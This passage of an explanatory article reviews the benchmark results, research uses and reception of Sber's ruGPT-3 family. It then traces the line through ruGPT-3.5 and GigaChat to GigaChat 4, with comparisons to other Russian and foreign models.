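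Iazykova and colleagues tested this repaired version without a language model, using hand-written rules based on patterns in the training examples. In the yes-or-no task, for instance, answering "no" to questions that begin with «правда ли» ("is it true that") was right for 89% of such questions in the validation set. In the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, answering "yes" if the first text has more than 32 words was right 60% of the time. Where no rule applied, their program gave the most common answer.

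The rules scored 46.8 overall, level with ruGPT-3 Medium, 3 points above Small and 3.7 below Large. On the yes-or-no questions they scored 64.2, higher than all three models. Iazykova and colleagues had no direct proof that the language models relied on similar patterns, but they considered this more likely than real understanding.

That argument applies most strongly to the ruGPT-3 scores and much less to the later encoder scores. ruRoBERTa-large scored 81.1 on the yes-or-no questions, 17 points more than the rules. On PARus, where the order of the two answers is arbitrary and the rules did no better than chance, it scored 76.4. The ruGPT-3 models scored between 56 and 60 on PARus, so even they had learned a little about cause and effect that can't be learned by counting words.

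### Judging grammar and summarizing news

RuCoLA tests whether a model can tell acceptable Russian sentences from unacceptable ones. For example, «Кошка сидела на коврике» is acceptable, but the same sentence with the masculine verb «сидел» is not. Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues (2022) collected 9,800 sentences for RuCoLA from linguistics publications and another 3,600 that language models had generated.

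ruRoBERTa-large judged 80.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 84.1% for human experts. On the sentences from linguistics publications it was level with them, at 83.5%. It fell behind on the machine-generated ones, with 79.3% to their 84.6%.

ruGPT-3 Large managed 56.8%, again under different conditions. The encoders had been fine-tuned. For ruGPT-3, the researchers took the probability that the model gave to each sentence, adjusted it for length, and accepted every sentence above a certain threshold, which they chose using labelled examples. This is a crude test, because a correct sentence made of rare words can be less probable than a faulty one made of common words.

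Accuracy also understates how well Large did. Zmitrovich and colleagues report a second measure, the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers. A model cannot raise it by always choosing the more common label. Large scored 0.29, ahead of fine-tuned multilingual BERT, which scored 0.19 and had an accuracy of 67.5%. ruRoBERTa-large scored 0.54 and the humans 0.63.

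Gazeta, a collection of news articles with summaries, offers the fairest comparison for ruGPT-3 because Zmitrovich and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on it, including the decoders. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both a model's summary and the one written by a person. ruGPT-3 Large scored 19.66, and ruT5-large, which is about the same size, scored 20.12. The gap is small, but when the researchers read the summaries, they found that ruGPT-3 tended to copy parts of the article, while ruT5 and FRED-T5 wrote more plausible summaries. Copying may lower a ROUGE-L score only slightly, since the score is based on shared words.

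Such measures can be misleading, as a sentence simplification test shows. Returning the original sentence unchanged scored 43.9, higher than every model except FRED-T5-large, which scored 43.95. The ruGPT-3 models scored between 38 and 39, partly because they changed the sentences more.

### Which models are still in use

The models' speed and memory use depended mainly on their size. Fenogenova and colleagues reported that DeepPavlov's RuBERT processed 297 pairs of statements a second on one V100 card and used 2.4 gigabytes of memory. ruGPT-3 Small used the same amount of memory and was slightly faster, at 319 pairs a second, but ruGPT-3 Large processed only 61 and used 7.5 gigabytes. Malykh and colleagues combined quality, speed and memory in one score and rated RuBERT the best of the Russian models they tested.

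Today developers use encoders mainly to make text embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A search engine can find relevant documents by comparing these lists. Snegirev, Tikhonova and colleagues (2024) introduced ruMTEB, the standard Russian test for embeddings, in *The Russian-focused embedders' exploration*. It has 23 tasks, such as search, grouping texts by topic and rating the similarity of sentences. They wrote that the newest Russian embedding models still relied on an outdated ruBERT. They built their own model, ru-en-RoSBERTa, from ruRoBERTa because it had the best Russian SuperGLUE score for its size, and added English tokens to its vocabulary.

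FRED-T5 has lasted best, as its encoder is the basis of FRIDA, an embedding model with 823 million parameters. *Wikipedia-based Datasets in Russian Information Retrieval Benchmark RusBEIR* (2025) includes FRIDA and ru-en-RoSBERTa among its search systems. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) report in *StaRSE* that FRIDA scores 70.95 on ruMTEB.

Larger models have since overtaken FRIDA. *GigaEmbeddings* (2025) ranks its own model first on ruMTEB as of December 2024, with 69.1, and Malashenko and colleagues report 74.16 for a GigaEmbeddings model. That model takes about seven times as long as FRIDA to process a sentence on an ordinary processor. In *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a successor leads the Russian results, ahead of the Chinese model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scored 71.42. If that comparison uses the same tasks, FRIDA is within half a point of the Qwen model, which is nine times its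 size.

None of these newer models builds on ruELECTRA, but another model, StaRSE, reuses parts of ruBERT. Malashenko and colleagues compared the tokenizers of a dozen Russian models in a simple keyword search, and ruBERT-base's gave the best results. They kept ruBERT-base's vocabulary and token embeddings, discarded the rest of the network and trained the embeddings further so that their average represents a whole sentence. StaRSE scores only 51.16 on ruMTEB, but it takes up 11.3 megabytes and processes a sentence in 0.08 milliseconds without a graphics card, compared with 111 milliseconds for FRIDA.

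## How the models were used and received, and what led to GigaChat

When Sber released ruGPT-3 in 2020, it said it hoped Russian researchers and developers would use the models to solve scientific problems and create their own products. Researchers began using them within months, usually by fine-tuning a model for a single task. Sber put one of the models into its voice assistants, and in 2023 it used a larger successor, ruGPT-3.5, to make the first version of its GigaChat chatbot.

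### Research uses

One of the earliest tests of ruGPT-3 outside Sber began as a course project by two students. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology and the mobile operator MTS tried to make the model rewrite abusive comments in neutral language without changing their meaning (*Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, 2021).

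Researchers first gave the model only the comment and the word "Paraphrase", then added examples, and finally fine-tuned the model on 200 comments that they had rewritten by hand. They tested it on 10,000 other comments from Russian social sites. Without fine-tuning, the results were poor. A classifier rated 93% of Small's zero-shot outputs as inoffensive, but only because they had nothing to do with the original comments. When the prompt included examples, 17% of Small's outputs were rated inoffensive.

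The overall score combined the share of inoffensive outputs (STA), their similarity in meaning to the originals (CS) and their perplexity (PPL), which stood for fluency:

score = (STA × CS / PPL)^(1/3)

The fine-tuned Large had the highest overall score, 0.23, calculated from its inoffensiveness (0.61), similarity (0.77) and perplexity (36.92) as (0.61 × 0.77 / 36.92)^(1/3). But a program that looked up the most similar inoffensive comment in a collection scored 0.22, although the comments it found usually had a different meaning. A BERT-based method that replaced only the offensive words beat Large on both inoffensiveness (0.66) and similarity (0.86), but scored only 0.14 because its perplexity was 210. Large's lead therefore depends on the fluency measure, perplexity, which was calculated with Sber's Russian GPT-2 and may favour the phrasing of related models.

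Large often changed the meaning. One comment called someone an idiot and told them to go and read a certain author. Large's version called them narrow-minded and suggested reading posts by the author's friends. The settings may be partly to blame. Dementieva and colleagues found that the model barely changed a sentence at a temperature of about 1, so they raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 50. At 50, if one token is 90 times as probable as another, the program picks it only about 1.09 times as often, so it was choosing almost evenly among the three candidates at each step.

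Zmitrovich and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on another detoxification dataset and generated text by searching for likely sentences instead of choosing words randomly. A classifier rated 75% of Large's outputs as inoffensive, and the outputs scored 81 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Medium had a slightly better combined score than Large, 53.1 to 50.8. *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for Russian Text Summarization* (2021) also describes efforts to make ruGPT-3's output less random after training it on the Gazeta news summaries.

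Sber's researchers entered XL in two contests in 2021. In one, programs had to put names and other phrases into their dictionary form, such as turning "в Москве" ("in Moscow") into "Москва". *Using RuGPT3-XL Model for RuNormAS competition* (Shavrina, Emelyanov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fine-tuned model was right 95.8% of the time for names and 96.5% for a wider range of phrases.

The other contest was in sentence simplification. In *rugpt3simplification rsse*, Fenogenova reports a score of about 37, which ranked second on the public leaderboard and fifth on the private one. Zmitrovich and colleagues later ran tests on the same contest's data, in which leaving every sentence unchanged scored 43.9. If both scores used the same formula, second place is weak evidence that the model could simplify text.

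Researchers also used ruGPT-3 as a source of machine-written text. *Findings of the The RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection* (Shamardina, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of about 215,000 texts, half written by people and half by 13 models, including ruGPT-3 Small, Medium and Large. The best detection program was right 83.0% of the time, compared with about 66% for crowd workers and 50% for guessing.

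Most of the texts were single sentences, many of them translations or paraphrases by other models, so those figures do not show that ruGPT-3 could pass for a human author at length. On texts of more than 23 words, the best programs were right over 95% of the time. Only ruGPT-3 wrote long passages from a prompt, and these passages and the human texts paired with them made up most of that longer group, so programs could recognize its longer writing fairly reliably. Shamardina and colleagues do not report separately how well people recognized it.

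The models stayed in use for years. *Automatic Generation of News Headlines Using RuGPT-3 Neural Network*, published in 2025, compares headlines from versions trained on one category of news with those from versions trained on several.

### Reception among developers

By 2025 more than 2,000 people had starred the ruGPT-3 repository on GitHub, and there were 439 copies of it. The project's page, *ru gpts*, lists programs that other people built with the models. Some generated exam essays or advertising copy. NeuroZhirinovsky (named after the nationalist politician), PseudoKant and DostoevskyDoesntWriteIt were parodies, judging by their names.

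The first release was awkward to use. The code for Large ran only on Python 3.6, an older version of the language, and SberDevices advised people who could not download the model to copy it to their own Google Drive first. SberDevices later provided notebooks that run in a browser, though XL remained hard to install. In the repository, 68 users filed 98 bug reports and questions, which took about two months to close on average. The developers eventually stopped updating the code.

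Outside researchers did not always accept the name GPT-3. In their abstract, Dementieva and colleagues describe their method as based on GPT-2, although they used ruGPT-3. Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova, whose work on ruGPT-3.5 is described below, likewise point out that it has GPT-2's original architecture with more layers and a longer context. In the press, *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021) describes ruGPT-3 as an adaptation of the English GPT-3, even though Sber never had OpenAI's weights. Sber's researchers, in their own paper, call ruGPT-3 a Russian counterpart of GPT-3 and say that they built it with GPT-2 code.

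### The voice assistants and the open weights

Sber's Salute assistant has three personas, called Joy, Athena and Sber. In 2020, Joy's small talk came from a Medium-size GPT-2 with safeguards against sensitive and provocative questions. Sberbank considered such safeguards essential for a chatbot that generates its own replies.

In November 2021 Sber replaced the GPT-2 with the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3 and gave Athena a separately trained version. The Sber persona kept a different algorithm. The new assistants could hold longer conversations. Before offering a shortlist of films, for example, an assistant might ask whether the user would rather travel to the past or the future, and whether they preferred a Norwegian forest or the Mediterranean. Konstantin Kruglov, the head of SberDevices, said the company wanted users to see the assistants as partners in conversation, not "soulless machines".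 *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* does not mention whether the earlier safeguards remained.

Anyone who downloaded the weights got the model without such safeguards. Zmitrovich and colleagues did not test it for social bias, stereotypes or hate speech, because they knew of no peer-reviewed Russian tests for these. In 2023, almost three years after the first release, they advised developers to run safety tests for their own applications before using the models.

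They did test whether the models could recognize messages that might damage the sender's reputation, such as sexist remarks. The fine-tuned ruRoBERTa reached an F1 score of 82.4 out of 100. The ruGPT-3 models, which were not fine-tuned for this test or for RuCoLA, scored about 64. A developer could therefore have built a reasonable filter for ruGPT-3 from one of Sber's own encoders, with extra work.

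### Yandex's larger open model

In June 2022 Yandex released a version of YaLM with 100 billion parameters, 77 times as many as XL. Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022) reports that Yandex trained it on 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text for 65 days, using 800 A100 graphics cards. The training took about 20 times as many card-days as XL's, on faster cards. Yandex said that few companies could afford to train such models and that progress might slow unless they shared their work.

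Sber and Yandex both published weights and training materials and allowed commercial use, but Yandex's YaLM needs far more memory. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 200 gigabytes, more than two of the largest A100 cards can hold, while Sber's XL takes up only 2.6 gigabytes. Sber's models were no longer the largest open Russian models, but they remained the practical choice for a student or small company with a single graphics card.

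### ruGPT-3.5 and the first GigaChat

Sber released the 13-billion-parameter ruGPT-3.5 in 2023 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial. According to ai-forever, Sber used it to train the first version of GigaChat. ruGPT-3.5 only continues text, so to turn such a model into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on instructions and good responses to them. Sber published the weights of ruGPT-3.5 but offered GigaChat only as an online service.

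In *Accessible Russian large language models*, Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023) tried to make an open alternative for companies that could not send private data to services such as ChatGPT, or that feared losing access to them. They fine-tuned several open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables of numbers.

They used two sets of instructions, one of which they had assembled from English datasets and machine translations of them. It had 250,877 dialogues in Russian and English. The other, Saiga, contained better and more complex instructions, but it came from OpenAI's models, whose terms ruled out commercial use. GPT-4 graded the answers to a Russian version of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, on a scale up to 10. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%.

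| Model | Instructions | MT-Bench, Russian | MMLU, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | own set | 2.18 | 24.1% |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | Saiga | 3.23 | 26.8% |
| XGLM-4.5B | own set | 2.18 | 25.6% |
| XGLM-4.5B | Saiga | 2.35 | 24.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | own set | 3.64 | 38.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Saiga | 5.04 | 42.6% |
| GigaChat v1.13.0 | Sber's | 4.03 | – |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's | 8.07 | – |

After training on the researchers' own set, ruGPT-3.5 did no better than XGLM, a multilingual model about a third of its size. After training on Saiga, it did somewhat better than XGLM, but with either set it did much worse than LLaMA-2, an American model of the same size. Kosenko and colleagues counted only 26 billion Russian tokens among the 2 trillion in LLaMA-2's training text. ruGPT-3.5 was trained on far more Russian text but on less than half as many tokens in total. Training mainly on Russian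 text was evidently not enough to make up for the smaller total and any differences in design and data quality.

GigaChat scored 0.8 points more than the best version of ruGPT-3.5 that Kosenko and colleagues had made. They describe ruGPT-3.5 as the model behind GigaChat, and if that was still true of the version they tested, the gap reflects Sber's better instructions or training method. But GigaChat scored a point less than LLaMA-2 with Saiga. GPT-4's scores are only a rough measure of quality, but LLaMA-2 also did better on MMLU, which doesn't need a judge.

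### Scores on MERA

ruGPT-3.5's results on MERA were equally poor. In January 2024 ai-forever's model scored 0.246 on ruMMLU, where guessing gives 0.25, and 0.504 on the cause-and-effect task PARus, where guessing gives 0.5. Its overall score was 0.208. MERA's *ruGPT-3-large* (2024) gives almost the same results for Large, with 0.245 on ruMMLU, 0.498 on PARus and 0.193 overall, although ruGPT-3.5 is 17 times its size. Large had scored 58.4% on PARus in Russian SuperGLUE. MERA words the task differently, but the drop to chance is a further sign that the earlier score came from fine-tuning.

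A second run in September 2024 raised ruGPT-3.5's overall score only to 0.213, according to MERA's *ruGPT-3.5* (2024). MERA labels it a pretrained model, meaning it had not been trained to follow instructions. This puts it at a disadvantage because MERA presents its tasks as instructions, which a model that merely continues text may not answer.

But this explains only part of the result. Llama-3.2-3B, which is a quarter of the size and also had no instruction training, scored 0.362 on MERA, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.404. ruGPT-3.5 also stayed close to chance on the Russian MMLU even after Kosenko and colleagues trained it on instructions, so it probably lacked much of the knowledge the questions require.

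MERA also includes some of the safety tests missing from Sber's own evaluation. In ruHHH, a model has to choose the more honest, helpful or harmless of two answers. Large scored 0.478 and ruGPT-3.5 scored 0.472, both slightly below chance.

### GigaChat's claim to be first

Sber trained the ruGPT-3 family on mostly Russian text several years before the GigaChat paper appeared. *GigaChat Family* (2025), by the GigaChat team at SaluteDevices, is therefore wrong about pretraining when it introduces its models as the first "specifically designed and pre-trained from scratch for the Russian language". The paper cites the ruGPT-3 models and calls ruGPT-3.5's benchmark performance "subpar".

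The full claim covers both base models and versions trained to follow instructions. ruGPT-3 had no instruction-trained versions, but ruGPT-3.5 and the first GigaChat already provided both types in 2023. Elsewhere in the paper, the team makes the narrower and more plausible claim that theirs is the first such Russian family to use a mixture of experts, a design in which most layers contain many small networks, or experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The open GigaChat base model has 20 billion parameters but uses about 3.3 billion for each token.

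Russian made up 26% of the web text collected for the new models and English 64%, whereas about nine-tenths of Sber's first ruGPT-3 corpus was Russian. The team adapted the models to Russian in other ways, including a new tokenizer. They trained the base model on 9.5 trillion tokens, around ten times as many as ruGPT-3.5. Without any instruction training, it scored 0.422 on MERA, twice ruGPT-3.5's score.

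### GigaChat 4

Sber had kept the first GigaChat closed, but it released three of these later models under the MIT licence. On 26 November 2026, at the AI Journey conference, it released its largest model, GigaChat 4, under the same licence. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that the model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token. It can take in about a million tokens at once, 512 times as many as ruGPT-3. Sber also published the base model and intermediate checkpoints, which let researchers study how the model changed during training.

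GigaChat 4 fixed 80.9% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 64.7% for Sber's previous flagship. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, it scored 71.3%, ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek 4.1 with 61.8% but behind Mistral 4 Large with 77.8%. On the difficult academic questions of HLE, it scored 23.9%, well below DeepSeek's 43.4%.

Few people can run the model themselves, since the setup Sber describes requires 16 H100 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the same time, Sber released a 37-billion-parameter version that fits on a single H100, but under a special licence instead of the MIT licence.
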